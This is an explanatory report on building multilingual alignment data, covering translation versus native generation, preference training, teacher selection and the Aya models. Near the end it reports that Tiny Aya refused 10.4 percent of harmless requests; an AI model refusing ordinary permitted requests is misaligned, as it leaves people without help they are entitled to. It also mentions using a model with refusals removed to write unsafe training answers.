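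The scoring method also affects which losses a test detects. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick an option, so writing terrible German doesn't lower its score. Similarity scores measure how much an answer resembles a reference answer, so a limerick that doesn't rhyme can still score well if it shares most of its words with the reference. Sant and colleagues found that directly translated data raised similarity scores but reduced instruction-following, which they measured with programs that check, for example, whether an answer has the required number of words.

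The gap between native and translated data is also harder to detect in weak models, which get so many answers wrong that a slight loss of naturalness hardly shows. Chen and colleagues found that the advantage of native data grew with the model's score, mostly on tasks that involve writing.

Native test questions don't always reveal the loss, however. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo strongly preferred native-trained models' answers to translated open-ended questions, but those models had no advantage on questions users had originally written in the three languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that the judges may have learned from translated data. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) provides a more direct test that doesn't use judges. It pairs a Swedish sentence in translationese with an idiomatic alternative and measures which one a model favours,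 and by how much.

### How much filtering helps

Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the Hindi study as evidence that quality matters more than scale, since 40,000 filtered samples matched or exceeded 200,000 unfiltered ones. They describe the samples as translated preference data, but in the Hindi paper the 40,000 are SFT examples, and Paul and colleagues trained on them together with 200,000 English examples in this comparison. The table gives the results for data translated by Llama.

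| Hindi examples added to the English data | Open questions (1–5) | Mathematics (%) | Following instructions (%) | Conversation (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.71 | 30.10 | 44.17 | 3.44 |
| 40,000 filtered | 4.29 | 40.79 | 45.92 | 4.67 |
| 100,000 filtered | 4.15 | 40.86 | 46.39 | 4.62 |
| 200,000 unfiltered | 4.18 | 43.44 | 43.77 | 4.43 |

The smaller set did better on three of the four tests and worse on mathematics. The differences are small relative to the noise. The conversation test has only 40 prompts, and its score fell to 4.30 with 60,000 filtered examples before rising again with 80,000. The largest improvement comes from adding any Hindi at all. The 2024 Hindi project saw no improvement from translated SFT data. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear, although that project's back-translation filter would have favoured literal translations.

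Paul and colleagues separately tested filtering on preference data, running SFT and then DPO with either the full Hindi sets of 200,000 examples each or the filtered halves. With Llama's translations, the model trained on filtered data scored higher on conversation (4.97 against 4.51), lower on following instructions (55.51 against 57.10), and about the same on open questions and fluency. Filtering halved the training data with little loss in performance, but it didn't make the model clearly better.

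The paper's other main claim, that Llama's translations beat Google's on every test, holds only for the filtered sets. With the 200,000 unfiltered examples, Google's translations did better on three of the four tests.

### Preference training on the model's own answers

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) translated only the prompts, 20,000 of them, from English into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two models, with 3 and 9 billion parameters, each wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language. A reward model, whose preference training was only in English, scored the answers. DPO training then used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one.

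Fine-tuning the same models on the translated prompts and answers made them worse at almost everything. The largest average loss across the European-language tests was 11.3 points, for the smaller model in Italian. DPO never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points, and its largest gain was 3.6.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the kind of signal each method uses. SFT teaches the model the translated answer as it stands, including *hart* in *dachte hart nach*. Preference training depends on a difference between two answers. Suppose the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

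$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_x$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $b_x$ is a shift that affects every answer to that prompt, for example because the translated prompt is awkward or the reward model marks Danish harshly. When the scores of two answers are subtracted, $b_x$ disappears. If the reward model would give two English answers 8 and 5, and takes two points off for Danish, the Danish scores are 6 and 3 and the order is the same. The DPO step has a similar property. If a clumsy phrase appears in both answers, training pushes it up through one and down through the other, and the effects roughly cancel.

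An error that affects one answer in a preference pair more than the other doesn't cancel out. If the reward model scores English turns of phrase higher, it will pick the answers that have them, and DPO will train the language model to use them.

The experiment also doesn't show that translation caused the losses from SFT. The 3-billion-parameter model lost between 3.0 and 10.6 points even when the researchers fine-tuned it on the best of its own answers, which weren't translations. SFT also ran at a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO did. Given what Chen and colleagues found about learning rates, I suspect the higher rate accounts for part of the difference.

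The gains from DPO are small on these tests. The paper's text reports improvements in 11 of 14 settings for the smaller model, but its main table shows seven improvements and seven losses, all under one point. For the 9-billion-parameter model, translated prompts beat English-only prompts in four of six languages, but English-only prompts do better on average when Italian is excluded.

The results on open-ended questions are better. One judge model preferred the DPO-trained version of both models to the original in all seven training languages. A second judge's results were similar for the larger model but less favorable for the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues also got small average gains in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish without training on them. They trained separate models for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and the judge preferred the trained model in each language. All 14 languages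 are European and use the Latin alphabet, so it is unknown whether the method works in languages such as Amharic or Khmer.

### Translated text in pretraining

Translation is also used to produce pretraining data, where volume matters much more than it does in alignment data. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on either translated or native web text. The models trained on translated text needed about 72 percent fewer tokens to reach the final score of those trained on native text, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Idahl and colleagues point out that the English source was of higher quality than the native text, which alone might explain the result.

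The standard tests did not distinguish a model trained on good translations from one trained on poorer ones, but a fluency judge did. That judge rated the models trained on translated data at least as fluent as the one trained on native data. However, people who compared the outputs blind preferred the native-data model in five of six languages, though with as few as 20 judgements in a language. In Norwegian, models trained on native text were better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster.

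Native web text isn't all natural either. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), a later release of the native collection, speakers of 23 languages read samples and marked text that seemed unnatural, including obvious machine translation. The estimated share of unnatural text ranged from 0–1 percent in Catalan to 24–30 percent in Czech, though one of the two Czech readers marked 34 percent of the texts and the other marked 1 percent.

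## Can models write alignment data directly in the target language?

In native generation, a model writes the data directly in the target language. For example, a model that writes good German can write a new limerick about carnival in Cologne, with lines that rhyme, instead of translating one about Thanksgiving. This avoids the damage that translation does to finished answers, but it adds whatever mistakes the model makes when writing in that language. Projects differ in how much of each example the model writes.

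### New answers to translated prompts

The smallest change to a translation pipeline is to discard the English answer and generate a new one in the target language. For example, a teacher model (a model whose outputs are used to train another model, the student) translates an English prompt into Indonesian and then answers it in Indonesian. If a project already has prompts from Indonesian users, the teacher only writes the answers.

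The usual problem is a clumsy prompt. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) measured its effect in Arabic, German and Indonesian, using a combined score for data quality and student performance. The data scored 0.85 when a 600-million-parameter version of Meta's NLLB translated both prompts and answers, 0.80 when NLLB translated only the prompts and Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote new answers, and 1.36 when Gemma both translated the prompts and wrote the answers. Writing new answers did not raise the score when the prompts were poor, though a better translator than this small NLLB model might have changed that.

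Rewriting the translated prompts usually helps. But in *The Art of Asking*, rewriting them only to sound more natural led to lower mathematics scores in Basque and Welsh than leaving the translations unchanged, while other kinds of rewriting led to higher scores.

### Prompt and answer from seed material

The teacher can also write both a new prompt and its answer, working from either a few example pairs or a document in the target language. Miranda and colleagues instruct the teacher to pick one of ten task types at random and to avoid the wording of the examples. With a document, the teacher might write a question that requires facts from two paragraphs, then answer it in a second step. For creative writing, the teacher can write a story first and then a prompt that would call for it.

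No translator touches the result, but it is only as good as the seeds. A teacher without a document may invent local facts, and one with a document can only cover what someone has written down. (Some projects also supply personas or a cultural knowledge base.)

### Reverse instructions

The reverse instructions method starts from a text that a person wrote and has a model write an instruction that the text answers. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024) used it in *MURI* to make 1.7 million pairs in 194 languages. One example starts from a Persian passage on heterotopia, Michel Foucault's term for places that are in some way "other". A translation model turns the passage into English, and an English-language model writes an instruction that it could answer, which is to explain Foucault's concept of heterotopia. The translation model then puts the instruction into Persian, and the final pair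 is this instruction and the original passage.

Machine translation affects only the text that the student reads, and the student learns to write from the human text. The method also doesn't require a model that can write Persian well.

Its faults come from the web texts and from the translator. Native speakers of 13 languages each checked 30 pairs, and in every language they found answers containing page headers, footers or other stray text. Many web texts are also odd answers to their instructions. In one Dutch pair, the instruction asks how to celebrate a birthday with a product called TimeTools, and the text doesn't contain that information. On a scale of 1 to 5, the fit between instruction and answer averaged 4.01 overall but 2.86 in Korean. In Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, the translator mixed in Standard German, and 53 percent of the instructions were not phrased as instructions.

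Köksal and colleagues then trained mT5, an older multilingual model, on the data and some existing datasets. The resulting model answered 36.0 percent of a translated multiple-choice exam correctly, compared with 31.5 percent for mT0, a version of mT5 trained on reformulated language tasks, and 37.3 percent for Aya 101, which had about 25 million training examples. In ten lower-resource languages, adding MURI data to translated Aya data raised accuracy on a classification test from 35.1 to 37.2 percent. Open-ended answers hardly improved, with a judge model preferring them to human answers 3.8 percent of the time, up from 3.4. That comparison would have missed any gain in idiomatic phrasing, because Google Translate turned the answers into English before the judge model compared them.

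### Which model makes the best teacher?

Developers often choose the largest model available as the teacher. Miranda and colleagues tested this practice with ten teachers in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Each teacher wrote 10,500 examples per language, a third by answering existing prompts, a third by answering translated prompts, and a third from seed examples. They repeated this three times and used SFT to train a separate student on each dataset, starting from OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Including additional experiments, they trained 240 students.

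The students took tests of factual and cultural knowledge, school mathematics, and choosing the better of two chat answers. For each test, the study reports how much of a known gap the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{base}}$ is the untrained model's score and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the version OLMo's developers fine-tuned. If these are 40 and 50 percent and the student scores 45 percent, it has recovered half the gap. The combined score adds four measures of the data: prompt diversity, answer diversity, fluency, and a judge model's rating.

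| Teacher (billions of parameters) | Combined score | Gap recovered by students, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.726 | 0.95 |
| Aya Expanse (32) | 0.706 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.595 | 0.72 |
| Command A (over 100) | 0.546 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.469 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini (undisclosed) | 0.461 | 0.84 |
| Granite 4.0 (3) | 0.312 | 1.14 |
| Granite Micro (0.4) | 0.304 | 0.45 |
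| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.140 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | −0.356 | 0.76 |

The largest teacher didn't rank first on either measure, and Llama 3.1 70B came ninth on the combined score. Neither size nor average benchmark score significantly predicted a teacher's combined score. The test of size included only nine models, so it can't rule out an effect. Within the Gemma family, the larger model scored higher each time.

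A different teacher, IBM's small Granite 4.0, ranks first on student results alone. Its lead comes from Arabic, where only its students had a positive result, even though its Arabic was among the least fluent. This is a reason to distrust the Arabic figures rather than to use Granite. Where the reference model barely improves on the untrained one, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies noise. Where the reference is worse than the untrained model, a student that improves gets a negative result. The Czech figures are also odd, since seven of the ten teachers have exactly the same score.

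Better students tended to come from data with diverse, fluent answers and long, diverse prompts. A formula built on such measures explained about 66 percent of the variation in held-out student results. The study's more prominent figure, 93.3 percent, describes how well four factors summarise the data measures themselves. Some of the 66 percent probably reflects languages rather than teachers, because German students did well under every teacher and Arabic students did badly under nearly every one.

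Gemma 3 27B is still a sensible choice among these ten. In tests on Arabic, German and Indonesian, it ranked in the top three with each of four student models. Teachers from the same family as the student also tended to do well, except for Llama. In Tagalog, a held-out language, a small Gemma student scored 49.52 on a Filipino benchmark after training on Gemma's data, compared with 47.67 for GPT-4o mini's data and 47.24 for public data.

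A native speaker on the team also rated 50 Tagalog examples from each of three teachers without knowing which teacher wrote each one. Gemma's fluency averaged 4.10 out of 5, GPT-4o mini's 2.80 and Aya Expanse's 2.48. Aya Expanse had come a close second on the combined score despite its low fluency, so developers should have a speaker read 50 examples, which takes little time. Developers can also combine several teachers' answers into one instead of choosing a single teacher.

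### Updesh: generation from Indian-language Wikipedia

Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built *UPDESH*, a dataset of 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. They reasoned that mathematics and logic depend little on culture, so for 7.3 million examples they used existing English exercises and had Llama 3.1 405B translate them into the Indian languages. For the other 2.15 million, less than a quarter of the dataset, Qwen3 235B wrote questions, answers, stories, dialogues and summaries directly in each language, based on Wikipedia pages in that language. These include about 374,000 question-and-answer pairs on Indian culture. They acknowledge that Wikipedia documents urban practices better than those of rural or minority communities.

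Automatic filters removed text that was in the wrong language or too repetitive. Native speakers of five of the languages then rated 2,000 generated examples on several qualities, from 0 to 2. Only 27 of the 10,000 ratings were 0, and most were 2. These ratings rule out gross failure but give little evidence about whether the Assamese text is good or merely passable.

To compare training data, Chitale and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 on Updesh and on three earlier datasets, including Bactrian-X, whose prompts are machine-translated from English. The understanding score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The writing score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the letter sequences in a model's output overlap with those in a reference text.

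| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, writing | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.33 | 8.91 | 53.17 | 34.20 |
| Bactrian-X | 45.37 | 23.81 | 49.25 | 24.45 |
| IndicAlign | 42.14 | 15.67 | 51.71 | 13.77 |
| Aya Collection | 42.73 | 9.69 | 54.41 | 13.93 |
| Updesh | 42.89 | 36.41 | 56.61 | 36.56 |

Updesh did best in three of the four columns, but Bactrian-X beat it on understanding with Llama. Updesh's large lead in writing is less impressive than it looks because four of the five writing tests are translation tests, and Updesh includes about 418,000 translation exercises.

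The same problem affects the comparison between the dataset's generated and translated parts. Phi-4 scored 32.04 on writing after training on the generated part alone and 1.80 after training on the translated part alone. Chitale and colleagues conclude that generation is superior to naive translation. But the translation and summarization exercises are all in the generated part, so the two versions of Phi-4 also practised different tasks. With Llama, adding the translated part to the generated one raised the writing score from 19.73 to 32.28 and lowered the understanding score from 48.48 to 43.97.

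A fairer comparison used 4,399 questions about health, education, money and law from speakers of 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o compared the Phi-4 models' answers in pairs. The model trained on generated data won 52.1 percent of its comparisons, the one trained on translated data won 46.4 percent, and the one trained on both won 61.8 percent. The paper's Elo ratings put the translated-data model above the generated-data one, but Elo ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons. GPT-4o is also a doubtful judge, since it agreed with native speakers only 45 to 60 percent of the time on fluency and on whether a character stayed consistent.

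### What goes wrong when models write

Sometimes the model writes in the wrong language. When Qwen3 had to translate English into Assamese for Updesh, it often wrote Bengali, which uses nearly the same script and has far more text online. Filters catch whole answers like these more easily than single stray words. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where a smaller Qwen3 model might slip into another language, and found that the wrong-language token was the most probable 56.74 percent of the time. Always taking the most probable token therefore doesn't prevent the error. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29 percent of the time, so developers can block the wrong-language tokens.

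Errors that survive filtering end up in the student model's training data. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* that SFT makes language mixing worse because it rewards the right words without explicitly penalising it. Adding a penalty for unwanted answers kept their models in one language.

Native generation doesn't remove translationese either. A model writing directly in German can still use *am Ende des Tages*, a literal rendering of "at the end of the day", where *letztlich* would be more natural. According to *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), text that models write directly shows some translationese in every language, even English, and more in languages other than English. Phrases like *am Ende des Tages* are grammatical, so a filter for language or repetition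 will pass them.

Teacher models can also refuse to write the data, which matters most for safety examples. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani avoided this by using a model with its refusals removed to write the unsafe answers. Miranda and colleagues told their teacher models never to apologise for struggling with a task. This keeps apologies out of the data, but a model that can't write a good answer will then write a bad one, which is harder to spot than an apology.

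Weak teacher models give less varied answers in some languages than in others. The diversity of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, measured as the average distance between their vectors, was 0.87 in German and 0.90 in Spanish but only 0.78 in Arabic. Gemma 3 27B stayed between 0.85 and 0.90 in all six languages. Low diversity limits the benefit of generating more data. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested generated training data for text classifiers. Performance in Azerbaijani and Welsh levelled off at 50 to 60 generated examples per category, while more human-labelled data generally kept improving it. Showing the generator even a few examples in the target language rather than English substantially improved its data.

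### When generation beats translation

The advantage of generation is clearest in languages that the teacher writes well. When Miranda and colleagues tested each method separately, generating both prompt and answer worked best in German for all three teachers. It was never the best method in Arabic or Indonesian, where the best method depended on the teacher. Answering existing prompts was Gemma's best method and Aya Expanse's worst in Arabic, but Gemma's worst and Aya Expanse's best in Indonesian. Miranda and colleagues suggest that German had better seed examples. The tests given to the students were also originally in English, which may favour data with English origins.

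*M-Prometheus* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for native data in training judge models. Native data beat translated data on everything except M-RewardBench, which is a translation of an English benchmark. The largest gains, up to 10 points, came when the judges had to improve another model's output.

In languages with less text, the results are mixed. *Kakugo* (2026) compared data generated from topics, scenarios or passages with translated data in 14 languages. The best method varied by task, and a mixture worked best for a general-purpose model. Training helped considerably in Javanese and Yoruba, but the untrained model did better in Telugu and Bengali.

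Miranda and colleagues found that the combined scores rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, but they compared only six languages. Arabic had the smallest share, at 0.65 percent, which is still more than six times the usual threshold for a low-resource language, so their results don't show how well any of the ten teachers would write Hausa or Lao.

People have to correct model-written drafts in languages that models handle poorly. *InstructLR* (2025) built 50,000 examples each for Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, West African languages in which existing models scored near zero. In a batch of 2,535 drafts that the project had marked as low priority for review, reviewers found 78 percent correct and made small typographic changes to the rest. Fine-tuning on the data improved the scores a lot, though the test questions came from the same generated set.

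Generated examples also can't replace ordinary text in the language. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, models not trained on ordinary Basque text did worse regardless of which instruction data they received. Combining Basque and English instructions gave more consistent results than using Basque instructions alone.

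## How did the Aya initiative combine volunteers, translation and synthetic data?

Aya is a series of open datasets and models from the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The lab began by asking volunteers around the world to write examples in their own languages. The later Aya models depend heavily on data that other models translated or wrote. Most of the published results come from Cohere's own researchers.

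### What the volunteers wrote

The volunteers worked on the Aya Annotation Platform, a website that ran on phones as well as computers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They could write a new prompt and answer, edit an existing pair, or rate a pair with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many had never worked with language models, so the lab filled the site with machine-translated examples for them to correct and learn from.

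Volunteers edited each other's new examples, and other volunteers then rated the edited versions. Contributors earned points and a place on a leaderboard. Halfway through, the lab added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings and urged people to expand short answers into full sentences, after which answers became markedly longer.

The checks still missed some faults. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic that contained no instruction, only a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. The site also had no way to correct a wrong language label or to flag toxic text, although nobody reported any.

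The finished Aya Dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, of which Singh and colleagues class 31 as low-resource.

| Origin | Examples | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New examples by volunteers | 138,844 | 68.0 |
| Edited versions of volunteers' examples | 43,641 | 21.4 |
| Edited examples from templates | 11,013 | 5.4 |
| Edited machine translations | 7,757 | 3.8 |
| Edited examples from xP3, an older collection | 2,859 | 1.4 |

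Almost nine tenths of the dataset therefore started with a volunteer. The number of distinct examples is smaller than the total because the lab kept every new example, plus its edited version if the edit changed at least five characters.

Contributions were uneven across languages. Malagasy has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79. A typical language had about 15 contributors, but one person wrote all the Zulu examples and another wrote all the Sindhi ones. A model that learns Zulu from this data therefore learns one person's usage, interests and opinions. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote all the examples. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but stopped when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

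The volunteers did decide some things that a translation system has to guess. For example, Singh and colleagues let them choose how polite each answer should be, based on the norms of their own community.

### From 204,114 examples to 513 million

The lab also released the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples in 114 languages. It combines 44 datasets that the lab converted with templates and 19 that it translated. A template turns existing labelled data into instructions. For example, it can turn Swahili news articles with topic labels into prompts to identify each article's topic, with the label as the answer. Fluent speakers wrote the templates, but one template can produce thousands of examples with the same wording.

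The lab translated the 19 datasets into 101 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. The volunteers' dataset makes up about 0.04 percent of the Collection.

Volunteers approved about 81 percent of the original Aya examples they rated, about 50 percent of those from xP3, and more than half of the translated data. These ratings favour human writing, but the raters were judging work by members of their own project, and the analysis covers only the 40 datasets with at least 20 votes.

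Translation also affected the test the lab later used. Reviewers chose 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of English examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, leaving out prompts that depended on local knowledge, such as why American football is called football when players mainly use their hands. NLLB then translated the chosen prompts into 101 languages. One prompt asks which is a species of fish, bleak or weary. The Spanish version asks whether "discouraged" or "tired" is a fish, so it has no right answer. Professional editors corrected the prompts in six languages.

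### Aya 101 and its safety step

The lab also trained Aya 101, a model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Its safety training used a method called safety context distillation. The developers instructed a teacher model to answer safely and collected its answers to harmful prompts. They then trained Aya 101 on those prompts and answers, leaving out the instruction, so that it would answer safely without being told to. Qin and colleagues' self-distillation also gives the teacher instructions that the student never sees.

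Aya 101's low harm rate in Yoruba is weak evidence that this worked, because the model understood so little Yoruba. (The lab later asked native speakers to write harmful prompts themselves, including some about harms specific to their own countries.)

### Sending each prompt to the best teacher

A teacher model that writes good Ukrainian may write poor Turkish, so *Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza et al., 2024) used a pool of nine teachers and compared three ways of choosing between them. The pool contained three general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Aya 23, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), four models the researchers had trained on groups of languages, and two built for Chinese and Turkish.

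Fixed routing chooses the teacher by language, so every German prompt goes to the model trained on Germanic languages. This works only if the developer already knows each model's strengths. Reward-based routing has all nine teachers answer every prompt and keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest.

Learned routing avoids the cost of writing nine answers and discarding eight. The researchers first collected the reward model's scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$ for the $M$ teachers on a set of training prompts. They then trained a small model, the router, to predict from the prompt alone which teachers would score well. For a prompt $p$, the loss is

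$$\mathcal{L}(p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(R(p)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(r_1, \dots, r_M)\big)$$

where $R(p)$ is the router's prediction, softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of shares are. If three teachers score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and training moves the router's prediction towards these. A new prompt then goes only to the teacher with the highest predicted share.

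Odumakinde and colleagues translated 10,000 English prompts with NLLB, which gave them 70,000 prompts in seven languages. They collected answers by each method and trained a version of Aya 23 on each set. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers to the Dolly test prompts. Compared with choosing teachers at random, reward-based routing improved the win rate by 119.5 percent, fixed routing by 76.8 percent and learned routing by 40.6 percent.

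These percentages are relative gains, so they sound larger than the underlying differences. On average, the three methods won 51.8 percent of their comparisons with random routing, which Odumakinde and colleagues describe as a 78.9 percent improvement. Random routing must have won about 29 percent, and the rest were ties. The abstract also gives 56.5 percent as the largest gain over the best single teacher, but the detailed findings give that figure as the average gain over single teachers and 28.1 percent as the gain over the best one, so 28.1 percent is the safer figure to use.

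Some of the gain comes from better teachers rather than better routing. The single-teacher comparisons used only the three general models, and the researchers' own specialised models already had an average win-rate gain of 14.9 percent over those three. The study also provides little evidence about low-resource languages. Odumakinde and colleagues report the largest gains in the least-resourced languages they tested, but they tested only Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian.

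Win rates can also mislead. While developing a later model, the lab's researchers found that it beat Gemma 3 in over 90 percent of Welsh comparisons simply because it answered in Welsh, regardless of quality. They stopped using win rates and had the judge score each answer separately.

### Preference training and merging in Aya Expanse

Aya Expanse, which the lab released later in 2024 in versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, added two steps to arbitrage. The first was preference training. In arbitrage, a reward model scores several teachers' answers to the same prompt, so the best and worst answers already form a preference pair. The developers trained on these pairs with DPO. They then had the model write several answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the new pairs, repeating this several times. As in CROCO, the model can pick up the reward model's biases,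 and here each round can strengthen them.

The second step was merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. The developers trained versions on different groups of languages, so that each could specialise, and then merged them. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models with the same architecture, and $\lambda$ is the second model's share of the average. If a weight is 0.2 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.29. Merging needs no further training, but the average of two good models may not be good, so developers test several combinations.

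### How Tiny Aya's training data is made

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent recipe, which combines almost all of these methods. The model has 3.35 billion parameters, covers 70 languages and can run on a phone. Its fine-tuning data starts from existing datasets. If both the prompt and the answer are good, the pipeline translates the whole example. Otherwise it translates only the prompt and has models write a new answer.

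The researchers first chose a translator for each language. They translated the same sample of text with Cohere's Command A Translate and with DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They scored the results with quality estimators, including one built for African languages, and used the higher-scoring translator for that language. This avoids using one system everywhere, but it still selects one of the two when both translate poorly, as might happen with Wolof.

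Next, models rewrote some of the conversational prompts, following the method of *The Art of Asking*. The first kind of rewriting removes traces of translation, the second replaces foreign references with local ones, and the third makes the task harder and more specific. If the translated German prompt asks for a limerick about Thanksgiving, the first rewrite would fix clumsy German, the second might change the subject to carnival in Cologne, and the third might also ask that the limerick mention a parade and end on a pun. For each language, Salamanca and colleagues again chose between Command A and DeepSeek-V3, using translation performance as a stand-in for writing ability. Translation performance is a weak test for the second kind of rewriting, because a model can translate German well without knowing much about Cologne.

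Three teacher models, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and DeepSeek-V3, then answered each prompt in the target language. A model acting as the fusor read all three answers and wrote a new one from their best parts. If one teacher gave the right date for a festival and another explained it in better Yoruba, the fused answer could have both, whereas arbitrage can only pick one of the answers as it stands.

The fusor was also Command A, so the final wording in this part of the data came from one model. Command A officially supports 23 languages, fewer than a third of the number Tiny Aya covers. Its fluency in languages such as Shona or Lao limits how natural the fused answers can be, even with good teachers. The researchers instructed the fusor to write only safe and helpful answers, so fusion was also a way to pass on safety, much like the distillation step for Aya 101.

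The researchers used this data to fine-tune one global model on all regions and others on regional mixes. English makes up 13.8 percent of the global mix and 46.2 percent of the South Asian mix. Wolof, Hausa and Danish each make up 1.0 percent of the global mix. The researchers kept preference training minimal so that others could adapt the model more easily. It taught the global model its name and its list of supported languages while preserving its safety.

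Regional training improved performance in the languages it covered but could weaken safety and the ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore merged each regional model with the global one. They tried three merging methods and several values of $\lambda$, and compared the results on average quality, the weakest language and safety. The resulting models were Earth (for Africa and West Asia), Fire (for South Asia) and Water (for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region). Translation from English improved by an average of 5.5 points in South Asia but only 1.7 in Africa. Merging made the regional models safer, but not as safe as the global one. Earth's safe-response rate in its weakest language was 77.5 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the global model.

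### How well Tiny Aya performs

The table compares the global Tiny Aya model with two slightly larger open models. All scores are percentages except the translation score, which measures how much the letter sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference text.

| Test (number of languages) | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly questions (66) | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
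| Harder prompts, many on code and mathematics (66) | 67.4 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| School mathematics (35) | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Multiple-choice exam (42) | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Translation from English (55) | 46.0 | 41.9 | 40.1 |
| Safe replies, average (10) | 91.1 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Safe replies, weakest language (10) | 87.0 | 79.9 | 53.7 |

Tiny Aya does best on everyday questions and translation, and its performance varies much less between languages, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on the Dolly questions compared with 24.9 for Gemma. The tradeoff is that it does worse in languages that other models handle well. It solved 72 percent of the mathematics problems in English and 65 percent in German, while Gemma solved 92 and 82 percent. On the African languages in that test, however, Tiny Aya averaged 39.2 percent and Gemma 17.6 percent.

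Salamanca and colleagues say that Tiny Aya translates better than Gemma in 46 of 55 languages, but elsewhere they put the number at 41. Their table of scores, rounded to two decimals, shows 37 wins, eight ties and ten losses, so Tiny Aya could have won in at most 45. It still leads in most languages, with the largest margins in those that Gemma barely handles, such as Zulu (0.38 against 0.09). TranslateGemma, a 4-billion-parameter model built for translation, matched Tiny Aya's average, and Tiny Aya beat it in only 12 of the 55 languages.

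The safety result comes from MultiJail. More than half of Tiny Aya's average lead over Gemma comes from Swahili, where 94 percent of Tiny Aya's replies were safe, compared with 80 percent of Gemma's. Gemma was slightly safer in Arabic, Italian and Chinese. Only 2 percent of the older Qwen3 4B's Swahili replies were safe, but most of the rest were invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant (91 percent), rather than unsafe (7 percent). Salamanca and colleagues found their models safest in languages for which the fine-tuning data included examples. This fits the RefusEU result for the larger Llama model.

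Command A judged this test and also wrote the fused answers used to train Tiny Aya to reply safely, so the score partly measures how closely Tiny Aya matches Command A's standard of safety. On a separate English test that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as where to find a murder of crows, Tiny Aya refused 10.4 percent of the harmless requests and Gemma refused 3.6 percent. Tiny Aya answered 15.5 percent of the unsafe requests, while Gemma answered 44.0 percent. Over-refusal in the other 69 languages has not been measured.

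Wolof is Tiny Aya's weakest language overall. The model scored 62.6 on the Dolly questions in Wolof, compared with 92.0 in English, and solved 19 percent of the mathematics problems. Its next-lowest Dolly scores were in Xhosa (65.6) and Yoruba (69.6), though it still beat both comparison models in the table in all three languages. In Burmese it solved 30 percent of the mathematics problems, while Gemma solved 38 percent. On a second translation test it scored 0.16 for Malay, against 0.60 for Gemma. Wolof and Danish have equal shares of the global fine-tuning mix, so an equal share of the data doesn't guarantee similar results. Two likely reasons are that the translators and teachers write worse Wolof and that the pretraining text contains less of it. The Dolly scores also come from GPT-4.1, and it is uncertain how well that model handles Wolof.

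### What the volunteers' work still adds

Salamanca and colleagues don't say how much of Tiny Aya's training data people wrote, and they did not train a version without the human-written data. The main test couldn't show what difference that data made, because the reviewers who built the Dolly set removed the prompts that depend on local knowledge.

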